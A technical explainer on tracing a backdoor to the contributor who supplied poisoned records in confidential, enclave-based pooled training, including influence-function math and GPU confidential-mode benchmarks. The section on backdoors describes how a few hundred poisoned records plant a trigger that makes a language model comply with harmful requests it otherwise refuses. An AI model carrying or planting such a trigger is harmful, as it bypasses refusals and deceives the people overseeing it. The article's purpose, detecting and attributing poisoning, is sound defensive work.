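# Running data attribution inside trusted execution environments without exposing contributors' data

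## What does it mean to trace a fault through data nobody may see?

Data attribution estimates how much particular training records contributed to a machine-learning model's behaviour. Developers use it to debug models, choose better training data and work out who deserves credit or payment. Whoever runs the attribution can normally read the records, but in confidential training nobody can. Several organisations pool encrypted data, and a model learns from it inside protected hardware that hides each organisation's records from the others and from the machine's owner. If the finished model turns out to be defective, the organisations have to find out whose data caused the defect without reading the data.

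Organisations usually pool data because none of them has enough alone. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of how cryptography and AI can benefit each other, gives the example of four hospitals that want to train one diagnostic model on their combined patient records. The combined records would cover a broader population, but health-privacy law limits what the hospitals may share. Banks trying to detect financial crime and companies trying to detect network intruders have the same difficulty. One established solution is federated learning, in which each party trains on its own machines and sends only model updates to a central server. According to the survey, federated learning requires a lot of communication, yields less accurate models than central training and cannot ensure that a participant's data are authentic. Central training in protected hardware avoids much of this, but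 organisations today still mostly pool data in ordinary clouds that comply with the privacy rules, and trust the cloud provider.

### How confidential pooled training works

The protected hardware is a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is an isolated area whose code and data the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that the host operating system never holds. Intel's SGX protects a single process. The newer Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a confidential virtual machine, which is an enclave that holds a whole operating system. Ordinary training software can therefore run in it largely unchanged. Language models also need graphics processors (GPUs), and NVIDIA's GPU confidential mode brings the GPU into the enclave. In this mode, the hardware encrypts the links between the processor and the GPU and between GPUs, as *Benchmarking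 Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes.

Isolation is of little use to a hospital unless it can check what is running inside the enclave, which attestation makes possible. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a cryptographic hash of the loaded software and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. A remote party checks the signature, compares the hash with the value it expects, and hands over a decryption key only if both checks pass. *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a draft report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), describes a key service that applies a policy on the data owner's behalf. The policy may require one approved version of the code, up-to-date firmware and verified hardware. If everything matches, the service encrypts the decryption key so that only that enclave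 can recover it. The report's worked example runs a finished model instead of training one, but key release works the same way in both cases.

Chen, Dethise and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning*, describe a full training system, Citadel++. Slightly simplified, a session runs as follows:

1. The parties agree on who takes part and on the configuration of the session. Each contributor encrypts its records with a key of its own choosing and uploads them to ordinary, untrusted storage. The records are now sealed data.
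2. Each contributor checks the attestation of a key service, which itself runs in an enclave, and then gives it the key and the agreed configuration.
3. The training enclaves start. The key service checks their attestations in turn, and releases the keys only if they run the right code with the right configuration.
4. The enclaves decrypt the records internally and train the model.
5. The model comes out, and goes to whichever parties the agreement names. The records stay sealed.

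In the simplest design, a single enclave decrypts all the records. Citadel++ instead gives each contributor a separate enclave, which computes updates from that contributor's data and sends them to another enclave that maintains the model. It takes this division from *Citadel* (2021). An attribution method that has to compare all the records with each other is easier to run in the first design, because no single enclave in the second holds them all.

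*VerifiableFL* (Guo, Vaswani and colleagues, 2024) points out that an attestation made at start-up proves only that training began from a known state. It may not cover the datasets, and even a hash of a dataset doesn't show whether the data is any good. If the agreed code runs on poisoned records, it produces a poisoned model with a valid attestation.

### Backdoors, and why nobody can simply look

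A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. An attacker can create one by planting training records that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour. Souly, Rando and colleagues did this to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available language model, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. The fine-tuned model refused harmful requests but complied when the trigger followed the request. It still mostly refused when a similar-looking phrase replaced the trigger, and its results on standard benchmarks hardly changed. A tester who does not know the trigger would therefore see a normal model.

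A small number of poisoned records can backdoor a model. Souly and colleagues also trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor every size, while 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. In the fine-tuning experiments, they varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples, and again the number of poisoned samples mattered far more than their share. In pooled training, a contributor therefore does not need to supply a large part of the data to corrupt the model that everyone receives.

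With ordinary data, a developer who had discovered the trigger would search the training set for it, open the matching records and see where they came from. Bing, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *INTCC*, note that people who fine-tune models routinely need to inspect problematic samples, and explain why enclaves make this difficult. Attestation covers only the software that the hardware measured at launch. Commands that an engineer types after logging in later are not measured, and they could copy the data out. Confidential Containers, a widely used framework for running software in confidential virtual machines, therefore disables interactive access in its production settings. Bing and colleagues propose controlled access, in which an engineer can give commands but sees only the results that an agreed policy allows. This would make debugging possible again, but the parties would still have to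 decide which results about a suspect record the policy should allow.

An honest contributor can search its own records and report that it found nothing, but the others cannot verify this, and the attacker will report the same. Checking the data before training helps somewhat. Chen and colleagues assume that a program inside an enclave can test whether a dataset is trustworthy without exposing it. Such a program might catch malformed or oddly labelled records, but at that stage it has no trigger phrase to search for.

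Even a correct attribution doesn't prove that a contributor is guilty. *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* (Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2018), which describes an early attempt at attribution with enclaves, allows for malicious contributors, careless ones with mislabelled data, and honest ones whose computers an attacker has taken over. Attribution can identify whose share the records came from, but finding out how they got there requires an ordinary investigation.

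### Three families of attribution

**Influence estimation** uses gradients, which show how each training example would change the model's parameters. A record gets a high score if that change would make the backdoored answer more likely. The score approximates the effect of removing the record, without any retraining, but the approximation relies on assumptions that neural networks usually violate. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested which examples score highly in practice by training small language models with and without particular grammatical constructions or facts in the data. The high-scoring examples were relevant on average, but did not always contain the construction or fact in question. The experiments did not involve backdoors, but the result is a reason to be cautious about accusing a contributor because of a high score.

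**Counterfactual retraining** trains the model again without some of the data and compares the two models. If the backdoor disappears when one contributor's records are left out, that is some of the most direct evidence possible that those records caused it. Sindlinger and colleagues used the same comparison to confirm that their models had learned a construction from the examples they removed. Retraining once for each record is infeasible for large language models, but testing contributors instead takes only one run for each. Training involves chance, so two runs on identical data may produce somewhat different models, and a small change in behaviour proves little.

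**Trigger-to-data matching** searches the training records for the trigger, or for records whose internal representations (the patterns of numbers they produce inside the model) are similar to the trigger's. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) sorts attribution methods by whether they use gradients, internal representations, embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for a text's meaning) or overlapping words. Matching includes all of these except the gradient methods. A match shows that a record resembles the trigger, which is weaker than showing that it caused the output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction explicitly for its own retrieval method, which reports what the model represents as similar and makes no claim that the retrieved data influenced the output. A search for the trigger phrase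 would return records from a contributor who had used it innocently as well as the attacker's.

### Sixteen contributors and 250 poisoned records

Later comparisons use the sizes in this invented case. Sixteen contributors each supply 62,500 sealed records, one million in all, to fine-tune a language model with 7 billion parameters. One contributor's share includes 250 poisoned records that plant a backdoor. After the model goes into use, somebody discovers the trigger phrase. The parties now know the phrase and what it makes the model do, but not how many records are poisoned or that they all came from one contributor.

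The poisoned records make up 0.4% of the culprit's share and 0.025% of the pool, or one record in 4,000. An attack this small is plausible, though the figure of 250 is somewhat extrapolated from the results of Souly and colleagues. They established it for models trained from scratch, and their largest fine-tuning set had a tenth as many clean samples as this pool has records.

Tracing a fault also assumes that the sealed records still exist and that the contributors will release their keys again. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* mentions that contributors could ask for an attested guarantee that the enclave deletes all data once the model is out. This would protect privacy, but an investigator could then search only what the enclave had saved during training. Even if the records survive, the contributors agreed to one training program, and an attribution program is different code with a different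 hash. A strict key service will not release the keys to it until the contributors approve it. The culprit has a reason to withhold approval, so an investigation can stall before it begins unless the original agreement settles the matter in advance.

A method that is to be of use here has to pass four tests:

- **It fits in memory.** The enclave has to hold the model and whatever the method computes from the records, such as gradients, which can take up far more room than the text itself.
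- **It is affordable.** The natural yardstick is the cost of the original fine-tuning run.
- **It names the right party.** A blind guess is right one time in sixteen, so a method has to do much better than that. A false accusation also does harm of its own, and "no clear answer" is often the better output.
- **It reveals little else.** The least revealing useful answer is a single name. Scores for all sixteen contributors give away more, and a list of suspicious records more still. Somebody who may submit any query they like could also ask about a patient instead of a trigger, and learn from the scores whether that patient's record is in the pool. This is membership inference. The computation can leak as well, because the machine's owner may be able to observe its timing or its pattern of memory access.

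How strict each test should be depends on who is asking. Bing and colleagues distinguish data owners, the processors who work on the data, auditors and the cloud provider, and much of their design follows from these parties' distrust of each other. In the invented case, three parties are likely to ask.

The model's operator wants to repair the model. A contributor's name would tell the operator whose records to leave out of the next training run, but it would rather have the records themselves, so that it could remove 250 of them and keep the other 62,250. The operator is also the party from which the contributors sealed their data, and it may make repeated requests because it will want to investigate every new defect.

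An accused contributor that wants to contest the finding can read its own records, which the operator cannot. But it cannot see the other fifteen shares of the data, so it cannot tell whether someone else's records would explain the backdoor better. It also needs proof that the run used the agreed code and the records the contributor submitted. A guilty contributor can use the same right to challenge the finding to study how the method works before its next attack.

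An outside investigator, such as a regulator or a court's expert, may trust none of the parties. Guo and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models to give authorities information about their training data on request, including its provenance, and that such statements currently rest on the provider's reputation. The investigator needs evidence it can check for itself, perhaps months later, but doesn't need to read patient records. Here the operator may be the one who objects because, as Bing and colleagues point out, a full trace of a computation can expose the processor's own trade secrets to the auditor.

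## How much memory and speed does an enclave offer?

Early enclaves were too small for modern models. When Gu and colleagues built CalTrain in 2018, Intel's SGX offered 128 MB of protected physical memory and no access to a GPU. A program that needed more memory had to swap encrypted pages in and out, which could slow it down badly. The 7-billion-parameter model in the invented case takes up 14 GB at two bytes per parameter, over a hundred times that limit, not counting any records.

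Gu and colleagues dealt with this by splitting the neural network in two. The first layers, which handle the raw records, ran inside the enclave, and the rest ran outside it on faster hardware. To choose where to split the network, they rendered each layer's output as images and checked whether a second network could still recognise what the original had shown. Keeping more layers inside protected the records better but slowed training. The split also left much of the model outside the enclave, so much of what an attribution method would compute from a record would be unprotected too.

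### How much fits today

Intel's later server processors raised the SGX limit to as much as 512 GB per processor. Confidential virtual machines have no small fixed limit. Their data sit in the host's ordinary main memory, which the processor protects (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*), so the practical limit is roughly how much of the machine's installed memory the host assigns to them.

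For language models, the GPU's own memory matters more. The two widely used generations of NVIDIA GPU with a confidential mode are Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200, and the newer Blackwell, which includes the B200 and B300. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* found 183 GB usable on each B200 with confidential mode on or off, because the mode reserves a fixed 700 MB, too little to change the rounded figure. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reported 267 GiB on each B300.

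According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, one confidential virtual machine can use up to eight GPUs. That comes to nearly 1.5 TB of GPU memory with B200s and over 2 TB with B300s. The operator of a B300 machine can divide it into groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs for different customers. Yin and Wang ran two such groups side by side, but note that attestation does not yet cover the host software that sets up the groups.

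The invented case could run on a single B200 with modest batches. Fine-tuning all of a model's weights with Adam, the usual optimiser, takes about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, the gradients and the optimiser's running averages, which comes to 112 GB for 7 billion parameters. By the same arithmetic, eight B200s could hold the training state of a model with about 90 billion parameters, or rather fewer because the intermediate results of each batch also need memory. A million records of 500 tokens (word fragments) each take up only about 2 GB, but a full gradient for every record would fill 14 petabytes, so a method that stores gradients has to compress them heavily.

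### Commands and copies

Confidential mode causes serious delays in communication but barely slows computation on data already in the GPU. Yin and Wang timed large matrix multiplications on a B300 at 99.8% of their unprotected speed. The GPU blocks outside access to its memory but doesn't encrypt it, and in their test that memory ran at 91% of its normal speed.

The Blackwell benchmark measured these delays on one host with two Intel Xeon processors and eight B200 GPUs, running each job with and without protection. The comparison was well controlled, since the disks, model files and GPUs stayed the same and only the GPUs' confidential setting and the virtual machine's TDX protection changed. The benchmark assumed the hardware was secure and did not time attestation or start-up.

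The first slowdown is in sending commands to the GPU. The processor starts work on a GPU by sending it a kernel, a small program that might carry out one matrix multiplication. In confidential mode, the command travels over an encrypted channel. Submitting a kernel took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. With all eight GPUs in the enclave, a submission took about 31 microseconds. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, measured a similar increase on B300s, from 7.4 to 26 microseconds.

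A delay of twelve microseconds matters only if it occurs very often. The benchmark tested this with a minimal imitation of a language model generating text, which submitted about 181 kernels per step. A step took 2.6 milliseconds without protection and 6.4 with it. Recording the whole sequence as a CUDA graph, which the processor can start with a single command, cut the protected step to 2.59 milliseconds, compared with 2.50 without protection.

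Attribution programs may not be able to take full advantage of CUDA graphs, because they often have to read gradients or internal representations in the middle of a computation, which makes the graphs harder to record. Verma and Drean mention interpretability software that had to run without CUDA graphs. When they switched the graphs off in ordinary text generation, the overhead rose by another 25 to 35 percentage points. Larger batches reduce the overhead because each command then starts more work.

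Protection also slows data transfers between the processor and the GPU. Neither can read the other's protected memory, so the driver encrypts the data and places them in a shared area called a bounce buffer, and the GPU fetches and decrypts them. In one of the Blackwell benchmark's tests, large transfers ran at about 10 GB/s. In another, the link reached 3.5 GB/s, compared with 51.6 GB/s without protection. The paper does not explain why the two protected figures differ.

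Other measurements are similar. Yin and Wang got 11.3 GB/s on a B300, down from 55.5. Verma and Drean got between 4 and 11 GB/s, down from 55.7, with pinned memory, which programmers normally choose because the GPU can read it directly. Ordinary memory, usually the slower option, reached 15 GB/s in confidential mode. A program tuned for unprotected hardware may therefore use the slowest option available.

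Small transfers are much slower, since each one has a fixed set-up overhead. In the Blackwell benchmark, 4 KB pieces crossed at 0.13 GB/s. Sixteen threads sharing one connection to a GPU sent data at about half the speed of a single thread. Yin and Wang avoided this by using several separate processes, each with its own secure channel, and reached 34 GB/s. With a loader built on the same principle, they cut the time to load a 59 GiB model into a protected GPU from 287 seconds to 8.4.

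Loading a terabyte of stored gradients into a GPU would take 100 seconds at 10 GB/s and nearly five minutes at 3.5 GB/s, compared with about 19 seconds over the unprotected link. The difference hardly matters for a single investigation, but reloading everything for each of a thousand queries would take days.

Faster hardware for this link is coming. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a scheme in which the processor and the GPU encrypt the link directly, with no bounce buffer. Both chips and any switch between them must support it. In 2026, the system used for the Blackwell benchmark still lacked the necessary hardware and driver support.

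Estimates of how much confidential mode slows a trained model vary widely, mostly because of differences in software. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports that throughput on B300s fell by 1 to 7.5%. The Blackwell benchmark found losses of 1 to 3% with adapted software and 30 to 40% with standard versions. Verma and Drean found that the delay between tokens increased by anywhere from about 1% to more than 100%, with the largest increases when the model served one request at a time.

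Much of the speed is lost because, in confidential mode, the processor has to wait while each result is copied back to it. Serving software normally prepares the next step during the copy. When Yin and Wang stopped the software from attempting this overlap, protected text generation rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 without protection. Attribution usually uses the hardware more efficiently than a chatbot does, because it can pass large batches of complete records through the model instead of producing one token at a time.

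Engineers also lose some of their tools for finding such problems. Confidential mode switches off the GPU's performance counters because they could reveal something about the computation. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, a separate development mode turns them back on. A team could use that mode to tune its attribution program on public text, then switch to full protection before processing the sealed records.

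### What training costs, and who did the measuring

Training on several GPUs adds a third source of overhead, because the GPUs have to exchange results at every step over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, and Blackwell encrypts that traffic. In the Blackwell benchmark, simple transfers over NVLink lost between 11 and 18% of their speed. When four GPUs added up their results, speed fell from 185 to 156 GB/s. The paper lists this as a 10% loss, but its figures give nearly 16%. Small messages slowed down more, with the typical delay rising from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

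Overall, eight-GPU training took 10 to 13% longer in bf16, a 16-bit number format. In FP8, an 8-bit format meant to speed up the arithmetic, it took 24% longer. The time spent on exchanges did not shrink along with the arithmetic, so it made up a larger share of each step.

Employees of Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, wrote the benchmark and have an interest in reporting a small slowdown. Disinterested checks are hard to find. Verma and Drean's company, Tinfoil, sells access to models running in enclaves. Yin and Wang work for Phala, another confidential-computing company, and NVIDIA makes the hardware. However, these groups measured separately and agree that communication causes the slowdown. Many of their figures come from single runs, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

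Verma and Drean's training results are clearly worse than Confidential.ai's, which is some reason to take them seriously, since poor results don't help Tinfoil sell its product. Verma and Drean report lost throughput, which the table converts to extra time so that the two sets of results can be compared. An 18% loss of throughput means the same job takes 22% longer. LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

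| Source | GPUs | Training job | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell benchmark | 8 × B200 | 41-billion-parameter model, bf16 | 13% |
| Blackwell benchmark | 8 × B200 | 41-billion-parameter model, FP8 | 24% |
| Blackwell benchmark | 8 × B200 | Mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion parameters | 11% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 × H200 | Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 22% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 × H200 | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 48% |
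| Verma and Drean | 8 × B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 27% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 × B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 42% |

LoRA has the largest relative slowdown because it reduces the arithmetic, but the processor still has to issue many of the same commands. The two groups also used different models and training software, so we can't tell how much of the remaining gap comes from the hardware. For the invented case, budgeting an extra 10% to 50% of the normal training time seems reasonable, and I lean towards the upper half of that range for LoRA.

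### Why an earlier study found slowdowns of forty times

Other published results show much larger slowdowns. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that protection made training on four GPUs 8.68 times slower on average, and 41.6 times slower for GPT-2-XL, an older language model. The researchers are academics at the University of Southern California, so commercial interest is less of a worry, but they had no working multi-GPU system to measure.

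NVIDIA had not released the driver the researchers needed, so they wrote their own encryption routines, ran them on the GPUs and added the time this took to that of ordinary training. When they checked the routines against a real H100 in confidential mode, the total running times agreed to within 16%. But this check used one GPU, so it couldn't show whether the routines matched NVIDIA's protection between GPUs.

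The study's account of the mechanism is still useful. In data-parallel training, every GPU holds a full copy of the model, works on different records and then combines its gradients with the other GPUs'. The GPUs pass pieces of the gradients round a ring, first to add them up and then to distribute the totals. With *n* GPUs, each phase takes *n* − 1 rounds, and in every round a GPU encrypts one piece and decrypts another. Each GPU therefore performs 4(*n* − 1) cryptographic operations per full exchange, or 4*k*(*n* − 1) in a training step with *k* exchanges.

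For GPT-2-XL on four GPUs, *k* was 142, which gives 1,704 operations per step. ResNet-50, a small image model, needed only 60. GPT-2-XL also processed one record per GPU at a time, so it did little arithmetic relative to the amount of encryption. When Lee and colleagues raised the size limit on each exchange to 400 MB, the number of transfers dropped from 145 to 9 and the slowdown on four GPUs fell from 41.6 times to about 3 times.

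Real systems avoid most of the remaining overhead. Blackwell has built-in hardware for encrypting NVLink traffic, whereas the emulation used general-purpose GPU code. Hopper doesn't encrypt NVLink traffic. NVIDIA has since released an eight-GPU mode for Hopper that gives all the GPUs to a single virtual machine, so no other customer shares the connections.

Verma and Drean still found a fixed delay of roughly 10 to 15 microseconds for each exchange on Blackwell, and nearly as much on Hopper. Since Hopper doesn't encrypt these exchanges, most of the delay must come from something else, probably setting each one up. Lee and colleagues' advice to send fewer, larger messages holds on real hardware, but the multiples they reported do not.

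### Beyond one machine

A model too large for eight GPUs needs several machines. Network cards can normally write straight into a GPU's memory, a technique called GPUDirect RDMA, but the Blackwell benchmark reports that confidential mode blocks it. Data must instead go from the GPU to its machine's processor, across the network to the other machine's processor, and then into the other GPU, so it crosses the slow encrypted link between GPU and processor on both machines. The benchmark did not measure how much this slows work in practice.

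A full set of gradients for the 7-billion-parameter model is 14 GB, which takes roughly 1.4 seconds to cross one such link at 10 GB/s and 4 seconds at 3.5 GB/s. Citadel++, which gives each contributor its own enclave, might incur this delay at every training step if the enclaves ran on separate machines. Sixteen full updates arriving at a single GPU would take about 22 seconds at the faster rate. Compressing the updates would shorten these transfers, as would training with LoRA, which leaves far fewer weights to send.

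NVIDIA's answer is to put more GPUs behind one fast connection. In January 2026, it presented Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack-sized system with confidential computing. Partners were due to offer it in the second half of the year, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin* (2026). In July, NVIDIA said Vera Rubin was ramping up to full production. NVIDIA promises in *Confidential AI Solutions* that models protected on the Rubin generation of chips will perform comparably to unencrypted ones. No one seems to have tested that claim independently yet, and linking several racks would bring back the network problem.

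The sixteen contributors' model fits on one GPU, so they don't need a rack. Eight GPUs in one machine could each hold a copy and compute gradients for an eighth of the records, exchanging almost nothing until the end. For attribution generally, protection adds little time to heavy arithmetic on data already in the GPU, but much more to moving data across encrypted links. A method that loads each record once and does a lot of computation on it should run nearly as fast as it would without protection. A method that keeps fetching small pieces of data, or sends gradients between machines at every step, will be much slower.

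## Can influence be estimated on sealed data?

Influence estimation predicts the effect of removing a record without retraining the model. A program has to read every record, but no person does, so the method suits an enclave in principle. It is difficult in practice because it needs a gradient for every record, and uncompressed gradients are too large to store or move.

### The influence formula

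Training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average loss over all *N* records, where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a record. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, set out the standard derivation. It starts by making one record count for slightly less in that average, works out how the best parameters would shift, and extends the shift in a straight line until the record counts for nothing. The result is a score for each record *i*:

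**score(*i*) = qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ**

- **gᵢ**, the training gradient, shows how record *i*'s loss changes as each of the model's parameters changes.
- **H**, the curvature matrix or Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss bends in every direction around the trained parameters. H⁻¹ is its inverse.
- **q**, the query gradient, shows how the behaviour under investigation changes with each parameter. That behaviour has to be a single number, *f*.
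- **ᵀ** means that the two lists of numbers on either side are multiplied entry by entry and added up, which leaves one number.

The average loss has zero gradient at its minimum. Removing record *i* changes the gradient to −gᵢ/*N*, and the parameters must move by about H⁻¹gᵢ/*N* to bring it back to zero. That movement changes *f* by about qᵀH⁻¹gᵢ/*N*. The factor 1/*N* is the same for every record, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

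For a backdoor, *f* would be the loss on the unwanted answer when the trigger is present, perhaps averaged over several prompts. A positive score then means removing the record would raise this loss and make the backdoored answer less likely.

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that H has an inverse, but neither is safe to assume for a neural network. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) therefore uses the usual substitute, G + λI. G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation of the curvature that is never negative in any direction. Adding λI raises the curvature by a small positive number λ in every direction, which guarantees an inverse. Even then, the matrix for a 7-billion-parameter model would have 7 billion rows and columns, so every usable method approximates it.

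### What the program has to read

The program needs the final model, every training record and the curvature, which depends on all the records. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when some of these inputs are missing. A substitute model gave useful scores if it came from the same architecture family, but not if its architecture was different. The operator might therefore be able to keep its exact weights out of an investigation. The researchers did not try to do without the training data, because attribution is defined in terms of individual records.

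Some methods also need a history of the training run. They follow a record's effect from the step at which the model saw it to the end of training, which takes saved checkpoints, the order of the batches and the learning rates. They avoid the assumption that training reached a minimum, but they have to match the optimiser. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, point out that existing methods assume plain gradient descent, whereas developers almost always train with AdamW, a variant of Adam. The researchers left a record out of a single training step, continued the run and compared the real effect with the estimate. When they adapted the formula to AdamW, its rank correlation with the real effects rose from 0.37 to 0.73 on GPT-2 and from 0.16 to 0.28 on Llama 3.2-1B, each at the highest learning rate they tried. (A rank correlation of 1 means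 the same order, and 0 means no relation.)

A hundred checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model would take 1.4 TB, or several times that if AdamW's running averages were saved too. The parties would have to decide to keep the checkpoints before anyone knew of a fault.

### From records to contributors

The obvious way to score a contributor is to add up its records' scores. Because the formula is linear in gᵢ, the program can instead sum the contributor's gradients and apply the formula once to the total. In the invented case, the sixteen totals would take 224 GB at two bytes per parameter and could be reused for every later query. This method would also suit the design with a separate enclave for each contributor, because each enclave would need to send only one total and some curvature statistics. The method follows from the algebra but has not been tested in a working system.

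The plain sum can miss poison that makes up a small part of a share. Suppose the scores of the culprit's 62,250 clean records scatter independently around zero. Their sum will typically be about 250 times one record's scatter, since 250 is roughly the square root of 62,250. The 250 poisoned records add 250 times their average score. The poison therefore stands out only if the average poisoned record scores several times a clean record's scatter. Records from one hospital also resemble each other, so their scores may not cancel out even this well.

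Adding up only the highest scores would reduce this noise, but it requires a score for each record. *Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026) does something similar for data from several source tables, correcting for how common each source is. It ranked the right source first in 57 to 67% of cases on three datasets, ahead of a simple baseline, but did no better than the baseline on a fourth. The sources in these tests supplied different columns of each record, whereas the hospitals supply different records, so the figures may not apply to them.

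Any sum of influence scores can also be wrong because records interact. If 250 near-identical records train a backdoor into a model, removing one changes little because the other 249 have the same effect. Each record therefore gets a modest score, and the sum understates the effect of removing all 250. This makes an attacker who repeats the same poison many times look less influential than they are.

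Heo, Yun and colleagues correct for this by adding a second term, which measures how far the records in a group push *f* in the same direction. If *u* is the total of H⁻¹gᵢ over the group, and H_f is the curvature of *f* itself, the predicted effect of removing the group is

**qᵀ*u*/*N* + *u*ᵀH_f *u*/(2*N*²)**

The corrected estimate has two parts, the ordinary sum and a term that grows with the square of the group's size when its records are alike. On six combinations of small models and datasets, it matched the effects of actually removing groups substantially better than the ordinary sum did. The largest model was ResNet-9, an image classifier, so the correction still needs to be tested against group removals from a language model.

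### Recomputing the gradients for each query

The simplest design stores no training gradients. When a query arrives, the program runs every record through the model again, computes its gradient, uses it and throws it away.

Only the curvature has to be computed in advance, and EK-FAC is the leading way of approximating it. For each layer separately, EK-FAC collects two small matrices of averages, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients arriving at its outputs, and combines them to approximate the layer's full curvature matrix. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have about 280 trillion entries, while the two small matrices have 16.8 million each. EK-FAC then corrects this approximation by measuring how large the gradients are along each of its main directions.

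In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) ran EK-FAC on 232,585 training sequences and GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters. EK-FAC stored only 2.1 GiB but took 20 hours to answer 487 queries, after 7 hours of preparation. Other methods answered the same queries in seconds or minutes once they had built an index.

Twenty hours is probably a poor guide to how long a single investigation would take. LoGRA, a method that stores compressed gradients, also needs a gradient for every record, but it built a complete gradient index for the same model in about 15 to 25 minutes. EK-FAC must therefore have spent much of its time on something other than one pass over the data. Li and colleagues attribute part of its long preparation to frequent transfers between processor and GPU, which would be even slower in an enclave. An implementation for confidential hardware would have to keep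 its matrices on the GPU.

Heo, Rosser and Kim provide a better figure for the invented case. On one B200, they needed 0.1 seconds per record to compute, compress and store gradients for a 7-billion-parameter model, with records of about 500 tokens. A million such records would take 28 hours on one GPU, or about three and a half hours on eight. Protection might add 10 to 50% to these times if it slows this work as much as it slows training. The program runs each record forwards and backwards through the model once, as one pass of ordinary fine-tuning does, so it needs modest compute compared with the original run.

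Better software should reduce the time attribution takes. *dattri-LLM* (2026) reports that its library for attribution on large models runs 3.2 times as fast on average as the fastest existing libraries. The library collects gradients from existing multi-GPU training programs without changing their code, which should make the attribution program easier for contributors to review.

Another approach avoids computing a separate gradient for each record. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) makes two adjusted copies of the model, one more likely to produce the output in question and one less likely, and compares each training record's loss under the two. The program needs only the two adjusted models, 28 GB in the invented case, and two forward passes per record. The paper reports strong agreement with models retrained from scratch. For a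 single known trigger, this approach could suit an enclave, because it does a lot of computation on each record and keeps only one number.

### Storing compressed gradients

If queries keep coming, it makes sense to compute the gradients once and store them in an attribution index. They have to be much smaller first. LoGRA shrinks each layer's gradient with random projections, and LoRIF, the method of Li and colleagues, compresses the result again. For each layer and record, LoRIF works as follows:

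1. **Project.** The gradient of a layer with *I* inputs and *O* outputs is a matrix of *O* × *I* numbers. Two fixed random matrices reduce both sides by a factor *f* (unrelated to the behaviour *f* above). With a factor of 128, a 4,096 × 4,096 gradient becomes 32 × 32, or 1,024 numbers. LoGRA stops here and stores all of them.
2. **Factor.** LoRIF approximates the small matrix as a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. It stores 32 + 32 = 64 numbers instead of 1,024. More columns and rows give a closer approximation but take more space.
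3. **Truncate the curvature.** With projected gradients, the curvature is GᵀG + λI, where G now means a table with one row for each record's projected gradient. LoRIF finds the *r* directions in which these gradients vary most and keeps only those.
4. **Score.** When a query arrives, the program projects its gradient in the same way and compares it with every stored record. Along a retained direction, it divides the match by λ + σ², where σ measures how strongly the training records as a whole point that way. In all other directions, it divides by λ alone.

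The division in the last step gives less weight to directions that many records share, such as ordinary grammar, and more to what is unusual about a record. The third step also makes finer projections possible by saving memory. With a factor of 16, the largest layers of a 7-billion-parameter model have about 176,000 projected dimensions. A full curvature matrix for one such layer would take 124 GB at four bytes per number, while keeping 256 directions takes 180 MB.

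The factoring loses a lot of detail. On OLMo-3-7B, an openly documented language model, a single column and row captured only about 31 to 39% of the projected gradients' energy (the sum of their squared entries). Even so, Li and colleagues found that finer projections were a better use of the space than extra columns and rows. Approximating a detailed gradient ranked records better than storing a coarser one exactly.

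### How accurate are the scores?

Li and colleagues used two main measures of quality. For the linear datamodeling score (LDS), they trained five models on each of 100 random halves of the training set and measured how well the models predicted a query text. They also added up the influence scores of the records in each half. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the models' measured performance. It required 500 training runs, so they could calculate it only for GPT2-small.

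For larger models, the tail-patch score was used. The program takes the records that a method ranks highest for a query, trains the finished model on them for one more step and measures how much more probable the query's text becomes. The score requires no retraining, but it depends on the step size, so scores are comparable only within one model.

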